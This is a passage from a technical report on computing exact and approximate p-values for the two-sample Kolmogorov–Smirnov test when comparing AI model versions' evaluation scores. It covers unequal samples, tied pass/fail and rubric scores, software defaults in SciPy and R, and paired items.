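R's one-sided p-value in the same thread, 0.0067, was also wrong. It is $e^{-5}$, the one-sided version of the limit, whereas the exact value is 1/252, or 0.0040.

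The table applies the three methods to untied samples of various sizes:

| Sample sizes | $D$ | Exact p-value | Smirnov's limit | SciPy's old correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0996 | 0.0326 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0135 | 0.0038 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.6 | 0.0524 | 0.0546 | 0.0310 |
| 12 and 12 | 7/12 | 0.0314 | 0.0337 | 0.0191 |
| 12 and 13 | 7/13 | 0.0243 | 0.0536 | 0.0328 |
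| 25 and 21 | 0.36 | 0.0761 | 0.1038 | 0.0790 |

The old correction is unreliable for samples of equal size. With three scores per version, it turns a p-value of 0.10 into 0.033, so a test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. It works much better with 25 scores against 21, where the large-sample p-value is too high and lowering it helps. According to SciPy's *1.3.0 notes*, that release replaced the approximation with an exact computation, so someone who reruns an older analysis may reach a different conclusion from the same scores.

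### Why unequal samples do worse

In 1957, Hodges examined the limit's accuracy for p-values between 0.002 and 0.05. With 12 scores in each sample, $D$ has two possible values in that range, and he reported relative errors of 9% and 23%. (The reflection formula gives the same figure for the second but 7% for the first.) Adding one score to one sample increased the errors to between 38% and 180%. He used the example to warn that a larger sample does not always make such an approximation more accurate.

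The rows for 12 and 13 scores in the table show the problem. With 12 against 12, $D$ reaches 7/12 when one version is seven scores ahead at any point in the ordering. With 13 against 12, a gap of 7/13 in favour of the larger sample at the low end requires that sample to have all seven of the lowest scores or to be eight scores ahead at some point. The first event is rare, so in practice the path has to go almost a full step further than the boundary suggests. Smirnov's formula treats the path as a continuous curve, which cannot cross a boundary without touching it. The formula gives a p-value of 0.054 where the exact value is 0.024, so an evaluator working at the 5% level would miss the change.

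With equal samples, a path cannot cross the boundary without landing exactly on it, which is also why the reflection argument works. With nearly equal samples, most paths jump over it, by about half a step on average. Hodges showed that when the sizes differ by a small fixed number, the one-sided p-value is, on average,

$$P(D^+ \ge d) \approx \exp\left(-2z^2 - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,z}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

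where $n$ is the smaller size. Smirnov's one-sided limit has only the first term in the exponent. For 12 against 13, doubling this corrected value gives 0.031, still above 0.024 but on the right side of 5%.

The error also oscillates with $D$ because the exact overshoot depends on where the boundary falls among the grid points, so the limit can be fairly good for one value of $D$ and poor for the next. Hodges found large swings for sample sizes of 12 and 13, which died down as the larger sample grew to 16. They reappeared at 17, where the ratio of the sample sizes is close to 3 to 2, and vanished at 18.

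The relative error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when the two samples are equal in size, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when they are nearly equal. Hodges estimated that samples differing in size by one need about 900 scores each to keep the error within 10% in the least favourable case at $z = 1.5$. Equal samples need only 20 each for the same accuracy. Experimenters who plan equal samples often lose an observation, as Hodges noted, and this puts them in the worst case for the approximation. One crashed run or missing answer has the same effect in an AI evaluation.

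### A bound on the p-value

For a quick calculation, an upper bound may be more useful than an approximation: if the bound is below 0.05, so is the exact p-value. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, proved in 1956, provides a bound of this kind for the one-sample test, and Massart found the best constant for it in 1990. The two-sample version would be

$$P(D \ge d) \le 2e^{-2z^2},$$

which is just the first term of Smirnov's series.

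Wei and Dudley found that, for samples of equal size, this bound holds for every possible value of $D$ if and only if each sample has at least 458 scores. Below that size, at least one value of $D$ violates it. With four scores per version and $D = 0.75$, for example, the exact p-value is 0.229 but the bound is 0.211. The relative violation is no worse for larger equal samples, so replacing the 2 with 2.169 gives a valid bound for all equal samples of four or more scores. Replacing it with $e$, about 2.718, gives a bound that is also valid for smaller equal samples.

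These failures rarely matter for significance testing, because they occur at large p-values. For two samples of equal size, with at least 108 scores in each, Wei and Dudley proved that the inequality holds whenever its right-hand side is at most $2e^{-3}$, or about 0.0996. An evaluator with 200 untied scores per version can therefore rely on the inequality at the 5% level, even though it fails for some smaller values of $D$.

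When the two sample sizes differ, the inequality fails for sizes 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. A computer search found that it holds for all other unequal pairs up to 200, and for sizes in the ratio 1 to 2 up to 300 and 600. Wei and Dudley conjecture that there are no other exceptions, but have no general proof.

When the sample sizes are unequal, $2e^{-2z^2}$ is too large, which makes it safer as a bound but less accurate as a large-sample approximation. It exceeds the exact p-value by at least 5% for all pairs of unequal sizes between 101 and 200. If the bound is just above 0.05, the exact p-value could be on either side of 0.05, so the evaluator should compute it.

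### Keeping small p-values accurate

Computers have made exact calculation possible for much larger samples, but the path counts soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. The standard 64-bit floating-point format stores about 16 significant digits and has a maximum of about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. With 29 scores per version, the total number of paths exceeds the range in which the format can represent every whole number exactly. With 515 per version, the total exceeds the maximum, and the calculation overflows.

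Programs can avoid overflow by dividing the counts by a suitable factor as they go and keeping track of it. Scaling does not prevent rounding error at the final step. Hodges's inside method counts the paths that stay between the boundaries, which gives $1-p$, and the program then subtracts this from 1 to get $p$. Just below 1, 64-bit floating-point numbers are about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ apart. If $p$ is much smaller than that, $1-p$ rounds to exactly 1 and the computed p-value is zero.

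Even with 30 scores in each sample, complete separation gives an exact p-value of $2/\binom{60}{30}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-17}$, but the subtraction returns 0. Somewhat larger p-values lose most of their digits. Wei and Dudley's method left too few significant digits in some p-values below $10^{-14}$, so they had to use upper bounds for those instead.

Such digits matter when an evaluator ranks many comparisons by p-value or combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which takes logarithms and so fails if any p-value is zero. They do not affect whether a result is significant at the 5% level.

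Viehmann's remedy is to compute the share of paths that *do* reach a boundary. Let $A(i,j)$ again be the number of paths to the point $(i,j)$ that stay strictly inside, and define

$$C(i,j) = 1 - \frac{A(i,j)}{\binom{i+j}{i}}.$$

There are $\binom{i+j}{i}$ paths to $(i,j)$, so $C(i,j)$ is the fraction of them that reach a boundary at or before $(i,j)$. The p-value is $C(m,n)$.

To get a recursion for $C$, divide both sides of the path-counting rule by $\binom{i+j}{i}$. Of all the paths to $(i,j)$, a share $i/(i+j)$ come through $(i-1,j)$ and a share $j/(i+j)$ through $(i,j-1)$, so the share still inside is

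$$1 - C(i,j) = \frac{i}{i+j}\,\bigl(1 - C(i-1,j)\bigr) + \frac{j}{i+j}\,\bigl(1 - C(i,j-1)\bigr).$$

Since the two weights add up to 1, the ones cancel, leaving

$$C(i,j) = \frac{i}{i+j}\,C(i-1,j) + \frac{j}{i+j}\,C(i,j-1).$$

The weights have these values because a path to $(i,j)$ has $i$ steps right and $j$ steps up, in any order, so a fraction $i/(i+j)$ of the paths end with a step right. The recursion starts from $C = 1$ at every point on or beyond a boundary and $C = 0$ at every inside point on the left or bottom edge.

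With three scores per version and $D = 1$, the only boundary points are the corners (3, 0) and (0, 3). The recursion fills in the grid as follows:

| | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **j = 3** | 1 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| **j = 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 |
| **j = 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **j = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, $C(3,1) = \tfrac34 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = \tfrac14$ and $C(3,2) = \tfrac35 \cdot 0 + \tfrac25 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{10}$. By symmetry $C(2,3)$ is also 1/10, and the last step averages the two:

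$$C(3,3) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{10} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{10} = \tfrac1{10}.$$

This is the familiar 2/20. The calculation contains no subtraction, and it produces small values by multiplication, which preserves their significant digits. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so nothing can overflow.

Viehmann is the better source for the formula when programming the method. The version that Dimitrova and colleagues print has $i/(i+j)$ as the weight of both terms, and for three scores against three it would give a p-value of 0.275 instead of 0.1. The error seems to be only in the printed formula, because they describe each step as a weighted average, and their software's p-values agree with a high-precision calculation.

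Viehmann found that a simple implementation of the recursion was about four times slower than the path counting SciPy used at the time, probably in part because the recursion requires extra multiplications and divisions.

### What software does by default

SciPy now uses this method, having adopted an implementation in September 2021, according to a note in Viehmann's report. But the documentation page for SciPy's *ks_2samp* still describes the exact two-sided calculation as computing the complementary probability and subtracting it from 1, with a minimum result of about $10^{-16}$.

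The source code shows that the description is out of date. For unequal samples, SciPy computes the weighted averages and returns the last one, with no subtraction from 1. For equal samples, it uses the reflection formula, rearranged to reduce the loss of digits from subtracting nearly equal numbers. An example on the documentation page, which compares 100 scores with 110 and prints a p-value of $7.37417839555191 \times 10^{-15}$, supports this. Subtracting a 64-bit number just below 1 from 1 can only give a whole multiple of about $1.11 \times 10^{-16}$, and the printed value is 66.42 times that amount, so it did not come from such a subtraction.

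For the analyst, the more important question is when a program calculates the exact p-value at all. The common packages draw the line in different places:

| Software | Exact by default | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, `ks_2samp` | both samples below 10,000 | large-sample approximation |
| R, `ks.test` | product of the two sizes below 10,000 | Smirnov's limit, or simulation on request |
| Apache Commons | larger sample no more than 10,000 | large-sample approximation |
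| KSgeneral, `KS2sample` | designed for exact calculation | – |

If an exact calculation fails, SciPy issues a warning and returns the approximate p-value. An evaluation script that suppresses warnings would hide the switch. SciPy's documentation cautions that numerical errors may accumulate in large samples, and recommends the exact method mainly when one sample has no more than a few thousand scores. Apache Commons, a collection of Java software, has nearly the same threshold.

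R's rule, set out in R Project's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests*, is much stricter because it limits the product of the two sample sizes. That product must be below 10,000 for the exact calculation, so a comparison of 99 scores with 101 qualifies but one of 100 with 100 does not. For 100 against 100, this makes little difference. When $D = 0.19$, the limiting distribution and the exact calculation both give a p-value of 0.054.

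For samples of 100 and 101 scores with $D = 0.19$, the exact p-value is 0.045, but the limiting distribution gives 0.053. Two analysts who test the same untied scores at the 5% level with default settings, one in SciPy and the other in R, could therefore reach opposite conclusions. R users can avoid this by setting `exact = TRUE`.

The discrepancy is smaller at the scale of a typical benchmark but doesn't disappear. Suppose one version has 1,000 untied scores and the other has 997 because three answers are missing. The limiting distribution then overstates p-values near the 5% level by about 6%, according to Hodges's average correction. This only matters for borderline results, but the exact calculation is readily available.

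### Accuracy and speed

Unlike some other programs, the KSgeneral package for R, documented in CRAN's *Package 'KSgeneral'*, does not switch to an approximation. Its developers, Dimitrova and colleagues, compared its `KS2sample` function with nineteen other implementations of the two-sample test. They took their reference values from a slow program that can calculate to any desired number of digits.

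`KS2sample` gave at least 14 correct digits, and typically 16 or 17, for up to 100,000 scores in total. Of the nineteen other programs, only R's `psmirnov` function matched this accuracy, and it was between 1.8 and 900 times slower over the same range of sizes. `KS2sample`'s developers ran the comparison, but the reference code is public, so others can repeat it. R's documentation credits Viehmann for the numerical improvements in its exact calculation, so the two most accurate programs use the same idea.

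Exact calculation remains feasible well beyond the thresholds at which SciPy and R stop using it. This is more useful than accuracy to 16 digits, which is far more than any evaluation needs. In an example with many ties, Dimitrova and colleagues computed exact p-values for up to a million scores in total and compared them with a large-sample formula adapted to ties. At 90,000 scores, the exact calculation took roughly as long as the formula. At a million, it took 114 to 266 times as long, depending on how the scores were divided between the samples.

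In that example, where one sample was four times the size of the other, the formula's approximate p-value was 1.8% too high at 2,500 total scores, about 1% too high at 10,000 and 0.5% too high at 40,000. Quadrupling the data roughly halved the error, the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate that Hodges found for nearly equal samples.

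## Tied scores from pass/fail marks and rubrics

The path counts for small samples assume that no two scores are equal, but pass/fail marks and rubric grades nearly always include ties. Suppose two versions have the same score distribution and each produces ten independent scores. If the scores are continuous, $D$ is 0.5 or more with probability 0.168, whatever the distribution's shape. If they are pass/fail marks, the probability is only 0.041 when every answer has a 50% chance of passing, and 0.0013 when that chance is 90%. The null distribution of $D$ therefore depends on the pass rate, which the evaluator doesn't know, so the test is no longer distribution-free.

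When no scores are tied, the largest gap between the two empirical distribution functions can occur after any score in the sorted list. Ties restrict where it can occur. Both functions jump past a whole block of equal values at once, and the order within the block is meaningless, so the gap can be measured only between one distinct value and the next. Pass/fail marks allow one such point, between the failures and the passes, and a five-point rubric allows at most four.

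The no-ties p-value is still an upper bound when scores are tied. For any assignment of version labels to the tied scores, breaking the ties in random order keeps every point where the gap was measured and adds new ones, so the maximum gap stays the same or grows. Random tie-breaking also makes every ordering equally likely, so the new maximum has the no-ties null distribution. A maximum gap of at least a given size is therefore at least as probable without ties as with them.

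An evaluator who ignores ties will not reject a true null hypothesis too often, but may easily miss a real change. With ten pass/fail marks per version, the no-ties test at the 5% level rejects only when the pass rates differ by at least 0.7. If both versions have a true pass rate of one half, a gap that large occurs in only 0.26% of comparisons.

### Holding the pooled scores fixed

A permutation test handles ties by holding the pooled scores fixed and reassigning the version labels. If the scores are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, all $\binom{m+n}{m}$ assignments of the labels are equally likely, even with ties. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a $D$ at least as large as the observed one, where $D$ is evaluated only after all scores tied at a value have been counted. The pooled scores alone determine the null distribution, so the test doesn't require knowing the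 pass rate.

Dimitrova and colleagues credit three sources with finding independently how to count these assignments without listing them: Nikiforov (1994), Hilton, Mehta and Patel (1994), and Schröer and Trenkler (1995). The method uses the same grid as for untied scores. A path that has passed $i$ old scores and $j$ new ones lies on the diagonal line where $i+j$ equals the number of scores passed. The count of permitted paths to that point is

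$$A(i,j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a block of ties ends at } i+j \text{ and } |i/m - j/n| \ge d,\\ A(i-1,j) + A(i,j-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The only change is that the algorithm checks the boundary at the end of each block, so a path may cross the boundary inside a block and come back. The source file *R/ks.test.R* in the 2021 R package smirnov implements this rule in a short loop translated from a program in Schröer's 1991 diploma thesis. Nikiforov's version gets the same count by widening the permitted region inside each block, so the usual rule that paths must stay inside the region still works.

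Schröer and Trenkler's own example has five scores (1, 2, 2, 3, 3) against seven (1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6). The largest gap is 3/7, or 15/35, just after the value 3. The blocks end after 2, 5, 9, 10, 11 and 12 scores, but a gap of that size is possible only after 5 and after 9:

| Scores passed | Old, new | Size of gap | Paths kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 0 | 35/35 | 0 |
| 5 | 4, 1 | 23/35 | 0 |
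| 5 | 3, 2 | 11/35 | 10 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 1/35 | 10 |
| 5 | 1, 4 | 13/35 | 5 |
| 5 | 0, 5 | 25/35 | 0 |
| 9 | 5, 4 | 15/35 | 0 |
| 9 | 4, 5 | 3/35 | 120 |
| 9 | 3, 6 | 9/35 | 80 |
| 9 | 2, 7 | 21/35 | 0 |

Each of the 200 paths that survive to the ninth score can finish in three ways, so 600 of the 792 paths stay inside. The other 192 give a p-value of $192/792 = 8/33$, or 0.242. Without ties, the same sample sizes and the same $D$ give 0.545. The smirnov package's test file, *tests/psmirnov.R*, compares the tied result with a simulation of ten million random reassignments.

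A tie between two scores from the same version doesn't affect the observed $D$. It still affects the count, because some reassignments give those two scores to different versions.

### Pass/fail marks and Fisher's exact test

With pass/fail marks, $D$ is simply the difference between the two pass rates. Suppose the old version passes 4 of 10 items and the new version passes 9 of 10, so that $D = 0.5$. The pool contains 13 passes and 7 failures. If the labels are assigned at random, the probability that the old version gets exactly $k$ of the passes is

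$$\frac{\binom{13}{k}\binom{7}{10-k}}{\binom{20}{10}},$$

which is the hypergeometric distribution. The gap is at least 0.5 when the old version gets 3, 4, 9 or 10 of the 13 passes. The numbers of assignments are 286, 5,005, 5,005 and 286, so

$$p = \frac{10{,}582}{184{,}756} = 0.057.$$

The no-ties p-value is 0.168, almost three times as large as 0.057. Neither is significant at the 5% level, but only 0.057 is borderline.

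Fisher's exact test for a two-by-two table uses the same hypergeometric probabilities as the exact KS test on pass/fail marks. The one-sided tests always agree. The usual two-sided Fisher's test adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one, while the two-sided KS test adds up those of all splits with at least as large a gap. These rules select the same splits when the sample sizes are equal, but may not when they are unequal. For example, if the old version passes 11 of 20 items and the new version passes 10 of 10, the KS p-value is 0.030 and Fisher's is 0.013. The KS test includes the split in which the new version has six of the nine failures, because its gap is also 0.45, but Fisher's test excludes it because it is more probable than the observed split.

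Collecting more data does not make the no-ties p-value more accurate for pass/fail marks. Dimitrova and colleagues derived the large-sample distribution of $D$ for scores with ties. For pass/fail marks, their formula reduces to a normal distribution with variance $q(1-q)$ for the scaled difference in pass rates, where $q$ is the pooled pass rate. This is the textbook test for comparing two proportions. At the 5% level, the cut-off for $z = D\sqrt{mn/(m+n)}$ is $1.96\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is at most 0.98, compared with 1.358 for continuous scores.

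The discrepancy is largest when most answers pass or most fail. With 1,000 independent marks per version and a pooled pass rate of 90%, a gap of about 2.6 percentage points is significant under the conditional test, but the no-ties test requires 6.1. If the pass rate falls from 92% to 88%, the conditional p-value is about 0.004 and the no-ties p-value is 0.40.

### Rubric grades

Now suppose that each version has ten answers graded from 1 to 5:

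| Grade | Old version | New version | Pooled | Gap after this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Here $D = 0.6$, which would give a p-value of 0.052 if there were no ties. To find the conditional p-value, we count the assignments that produce a gap of at least 0.6 after some grade. This cannot happen after grade 1, because only three scores are at or below it, or after grade 4, because only two scores are above it.

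After grade 2, eight scores have been passed, and the old version must have at least seven of them. There are $8 \times 220 + 66 = 1{,}826$ such assignments. After grade 3, thirteen scores have been passed, and the old version must have all ten of its scores among them, which happens in 286 assignments. Ninety assignments meet both conditions, leaving 2,022 in total. Another 2,022 favour the other version, so

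$$p = \frac{4{,}044}{184{,}756} = 0.022.$$

The result is significant at the 5% level when the count allows for ties. Without ties, 9,690 orderings would have reached 0.6, but more than half of them reach it only at points inside a block of tied scores, so the count excludes them.

The same correction applies to the first example in this report, with ten grades from 0 to 2 per version and $D = 0.3$. The p-value falls from 0.79 to 0.50, which is still no evidence of a difference.

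### Exact given the pooled scores

These p-values are exact conditional on the pooled scores. If the null hypothesis is true, then among all evaluations that produce the same pooled scores, the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Because this holds for every possible pool, it also holds on average over all pools. The test's false positive rate therefore never exceeds its significance level, for any score distribution and any sample size.

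Theorem 2.1 of Dimitrova and colleagues compares the cut-off found by reassigning labels within the observed pool with the cut-off for fresh scores from a mixture of the two versions' distributions. As both samples grow, the difference between the scaled cut-offs tends to zero, even if the distributions have jumps and the two versions really differ. Conditioning on the pool therefore makes almost no difference to the cut-off when samples are large. Dimitrova and colleagues say that earlier work on the recursion lacked this justification. Control of false positives does not depend on the theorem, because the argument from equally likely labels works for any sample size.

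With ten marks per version, conditioning on the pool can change whether a result is significant. An evaluator who prefers not to condition could calculate the probability of a gap of 0.5 or more for every possible pass rate and take the highest. The maximum is 0.041, at a pass rate of 50%, so 4 of 10 against 9 of 10 would be significant at the 5% level, whereas the conditional p-value of 0.057 is not. Both methods keep the false-positive rate at or below the significance level, provided that the evaluator chooses between them before seeing the marks. The conditional method extends more easily to rubrics, because the unconditional method has to search over four unknown probabilities for a five-point scale instead of one.

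The conditional test is also conservative, because tied scores leave even fewer possible values of $D$. With 13 passes in a pool of 20, the next possible gap above 0.5 is 0.7, which has a p-value of 0.003. At a pass rate of 50%, the conditional test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.26% for the no-ties test. The mid-p-value for 4 passes out of 10 against 9 out of 10 is 0.030.

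### What R, SciPy and KSgeneral return

The common programs treat ties differently. For the three examples above, their methods give the following p-values:

| Program | Pass/fail, $D = 0.5$ | Rubric, $D = 0.6$ | Schröer and Trenkler, $D = 3/7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, from version 4.2 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.242 |
| R, earlier versions | 0.164 | 0.055 | 0.658 |
| SciPy, `ks_2samp` | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.545 |
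| KSgeneral, default | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.242 |
| KSgeneral, `conservative = T` | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.545 |

Earlier versions of R did not calculate exact p-values for tied data. The 2018 source code, R Project's *ks.test.R*, issues the warning "cannot compute exact p-value with ties" and uses an approximation instead, Smirnov's limit for continuous scores. When a user asked about the message, Barradas (2018), in *ks.test ; impossible to calculate exact exact value with ex-aequos*, replied that it was a warning, not an error, and quoted the help page. The reply also mentioned setting `exact = FALSE` as a workaround, but this gives the same approximation with a different warning.

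Torsten Hothorn added exact p-values for tied data to `ks.test` in February 2022, according to a change log from the R Project (2022). Maechler (2023) confirmed to a user in *Confusion about ks.test() handling of ties and exact vs approximate results* that the help page was out of date in saying that ties always cause a warning. The R Project has since corrected the page, which now includes Schröer and Trenkler's example.

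R users can still accidentally get the no-ties p-value in two ways. One is to call the underlying function, `psmirnov`, without the pooled scores, in which case it assumes there are no ties, as R Project's *Distribution of the Smirnov Statistic* explains. The other is to test a large benchmark with the default settings, because above R's default sample-size limit for exact calculation, `ks.test` uses Smirnov's approximation, which ignores ties. For the fall from 92% to 88% on 1,000 marks per version, the default p-value is 0.40, but with `exact = TRUE` it is about 0.004.

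SciPy's `ks_2samp` also gives 0.40 in that case, and no setting corrects it. SciPy's documentation describes the scores as draws from a continuous distribution and does not mention ties. The function's "exact" method counts paths as Hodges did, so its p-value is exact for scores without ties but not for pass/fail marks. A SciPy notebook, *resampling tutorial 2a*, suggests the library's general `permutation_test` function for a related rank test when there are ties. The same function can use $D$ as its statistic.

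KSgeneral calculates the conditional p-value by default. RDocumentation's *KS2sample* recommends `conservative = T` when the underlying scores are continuous and the ties come from rounding. This setting returns the no-ties p-value. Rounding can only reduce $D$, so the returned p-value is an upper bound on the one the unrounded scores would have given.

The page also says that the conditional p-value is "no longer relevant" for rounded data, which is too strong. If the unrounded scores of two versions have the same distribution and are rounded the same way, the rounded scores also have the same distribution. Reassigning the labels of the rounded scores is therefore still a valid test, and its p-value is never larger than the one from the conservative option.

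Any program that counts assignments must include those whose $D$ equals the observed value. Rounding can make two equal gaps differ in the last digit, so a strict comparison might leave some of these assignments out. Dropping all of them from the pass/fail example would reduce the p-value from 0.057 to 0.003. To avoid this, `KS2sample` allows a tolerance, $10^{-8}$ by default, and the code in *R/ks.test.R* moves the threshold to a point between two attainable values.

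### Adding noise to break ties

Another way to remove ties is to add a tiny random number to every score and then apply the no-ties test. Apache Commons' *Reimplement the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* describes an older version of the library that did this automatically. The documentation for Hipparchus, another Java library, describes the same behaviour for small samples with ties.

The noise leaves the scores exchangeable, so the test keeps its false-positive rate within the level. The trouble is that the p-value depends on the random numbers. With 4 passes of 10 against 9 of 10, the noise puts the failures in random order and the passes in random order, and $D$ can come out anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9:

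| $D$ after adding noise | Probability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.168 |
| 0.6 | 38% | 0.052 |
| 0.7 or more | 11% | 0.012 or less |

Given identical marks, about one analyst in nine would call the change significant at the 5% level. Anyone who reran the script until the result was significant would need nine attempts on average. Counting the label assignments gives a p-value of 0.057 every time.

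The Apache Commons proposal also points out that the program added noise to all the scores, even those that weren't tied, so it could reverse the order of two different scores that were extremely close. The proposal recommends reporting the largest $D$ that any way of breaking the ties could produce. If this maximum equals the observed $D$, the ties have not affected the statistic. In the pass/fail example, the maximum is 0.9 and the observed $D$ is 0.5. This check is useful when ties hide a real order, as they do with rounded scores, but two passes on a pass/fail item have no hidden order.

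### Monte Carlo permutation

Instead of counting every assignment, an evaluator can draw a random sample of them. Konstantinou, Mrkvička and Myllymäki (2024), in *The power of visualizing distributional differences*, describe the procedure for $D$ and note that it works for small samples and for scores that are not continuous. The program pools the scores, picks $m$ of them at random without replacement for the old version and gives the rest to the new one. It then computes $D$ and repeats the process $B$ times. If $b$ of the simulated values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

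$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the observed assignment along with the $B$ simulated assignments. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed $D$ is one of $B+1$ exchangeable values, so the probability that it ranks among the $r$ largest is at most $r/(B+1)$.

The simpler fraction $b/B$ lacks this guarantee, and it can be zero. Suppose $B = 19$ and all 20 values of $D$ are different. Under the null hypothesis, the observed value is the largest 5% of the time, and the evaluator would then report a p-value of zero instead of the correct 1/20. A p-value of zero would mean that the observed result was impossible under the null hypothesis, but the observed assignment is always possible.

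The number of reassignments limits how small the p-value can be. `ks.test` uses 2,000 by default when the user asks for a simulation, so under the $(b+1)/(B+1)$ rule the p-value can't fall below 1/2001, or about 0.0005. An evaluator who tests 100 tasks and divides the 5% level by 100 needs at least 1,999 reassignments per task for any result to be significant.

Like adding noise, simulation makes the p-value somewhat random, but the evaluator can reduce this randomness by using more reassignments. In the pass/fail example, the p-value is 0.057. An estimate from 2,000 reassignments has a standard error of 0.005, and about 7% of such simulations would return 0.05 or less. With 100,000 reassignments, the standard error falls to 0.0007 and an estimate that low is practically impossible.

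When scores are tied, many simulated values of $D$ will equal the observed one. Konstantinou and colleagues point out that such a test remains valid but becomes conservative when its statistics tie. *Exact Nonparametric Two-Sample Homogeneity Tests for Possibly Discrete Distributions* proposes adjusting the Monte Carlo procedure for discrete data to control the test's size.

Path counting is fast enough for $D$ that simulation is seldom necessary. Simulation is more useful for statistics that path counting can't handle. Dimitrova and colleagues note that their recursion doesn't extend directly to the Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests, which add up the squared gaps across the whole scale instead of taking the largest. Randomly reassigning the labels works unchanged for these statistics, as long as every assignment is equally likely under the null hypothesis.

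## Two versions scored on the same items

An ordinary permutation test reassigns the version labels freely across the pooled scores. When both versions have answered the same benchmark, many of those assignments could never have occurred, because each version has exactly one score per item. A free reassignment may give the old version both scores on an easy item and neither score on a hard one, so the reassigned samples can differ in difficulty even though the real samples do not. The reassignments therefore tend to produce larger values of $D$ than an unchanged model would, and the p-value is usually too large.

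The remedy is to swap scores only within an item. With one run per version, this takes a few lines of code, and it can make a change that seemed unremarkable statistically significant.

### Two null hypotheses

When two versions are scored on the same items, "no change" can mean two things. Under the item-by-item null, both versions have the same score distribution on every item. This is true if the update altered nothing that affects the scores. Under the overall null, the two versions have the same score distribution when pooled over items, but their distributions may differ on particular items.

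Suppose half the items test mathematics and half test programming. The old version has a 90% chance of passing each mathematics item and a 50% chance of passing each programming item, and the update swaps these probabilities. Both versions pass 70% of items on average, so the overall null is true, but the item-by-item null is false for every item. A company whose customers write programs would want to know about this change, though someone who only needs the average score might not.

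Economists face the same choice with data that follow people or firms over time. In *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data*, Bugni, Bunting and Ren (2024) call the overall null "marginal homogeneity" and study how to test it when repeated measurements of the same person or firm depend on each other.

### Why the ordinary test is conservative

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the old and new scores on item $i$. Suppose the $n$ items are drawn independently from a population and the overall null is true, so both scores have the same distribution function $F$. Let $H(s,t)$ be their joint distribution function, the probability that $A_i \le s$ and $B_i \le t$.

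At a threshold $t$, an item adds $1/n$ to the gap $\hat F_A(t) - \hat F_B(t)$ if only its old score is at or below $t$. It subtracts $1/n$ if only its new score is, and otherwise has no effect. The two cases are equally probable because the distributions agree, so the expected contribution is zero and its variance is $1/n^2$ times the probability that exactly one of the two scores is at or below $t$. That probability is

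$$[F(t) - H(t,t)] + [F(t) - H(t,t)] = 2[F(t) - H(t,t)].$$

Adding up the variances of $n$ independent items gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\hat F_A(t) - \hat F_B(t)\bigr] = \frac{2}{n}\bigl[F(t) - H(t,t)\bigr].$$

For independent samples, $H(t,t) = F(t)^2$ and the variance is $2F(t)[1-F(t)]/n$. If the old and new scores are positively dependent, $H(t,t)$ is larger than $F(t)^2$ and the variance is smaller. It equals the independent-sample variance multiplied by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the events "the old score is at most $t$" and "the new score is at most $t$".

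Shared difficulty creates this positive dependence. Suppose the item-by-item null is true and the versions answer independently given the item. If $F_i(t)$ is the distribution function of the score on item $i$, then $H(t,t)$ is the average of $F_i(t)^2$ over items. This is at least the square of the average $F_i(t)$, with equality only if every item has the same $F_i(t)$. If the evaluator treats the items as fixed, the variance is $\frac{2}{n^2}\sum F_i(t)[1-F_i(t)]$, which is the same formula with an average over the benchmark instead of the population.

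On a large pass/fail benchmark, the unpaired conditional test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis only about 0.6% of the time if the correlation between the two versions' scores is 0.5, and about 0.001% of the time if it is 0.8. Such correlations are common. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found values between 0.45 and 0.99 for neighbouring models at the top of a public leaderboard. The unpaired test is also less likely to detect real changes, because it allows for noise that scoring both versions on the same items has already removed.

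The two versions' results can be negatively dependent if the item-by-item null is false. In an extreme case, the old version passes every mathematics item and fails every programming item, and the new version does the opposite. If each item is equally likely to be of either kind, the overall null is true, but the variance of the difference in pass rates is twice what it would be with independent samples. The unpaired test at the 5% level would reject the overall null about 17% of the time. Successive versions of one model are unlikely to have such opposite strengths.

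### Pass/fail marks and McNemar's test

Suppose the old version passes 60 of 100 items and the new version passes 68:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The new version gained ten items and lost two. The other 88 are irrelevant to the test, because swapping two equal marks changes nothing. Under the item-by-item null, each of the 12 changed items was as likely to be a loss as a gain, like 12 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least ten gains is

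$$\frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = \frac{66+12+1}{4096} = \frac{79}{4096}.$$

Doubling this probability to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of $158/4096 = 0.039$. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947.

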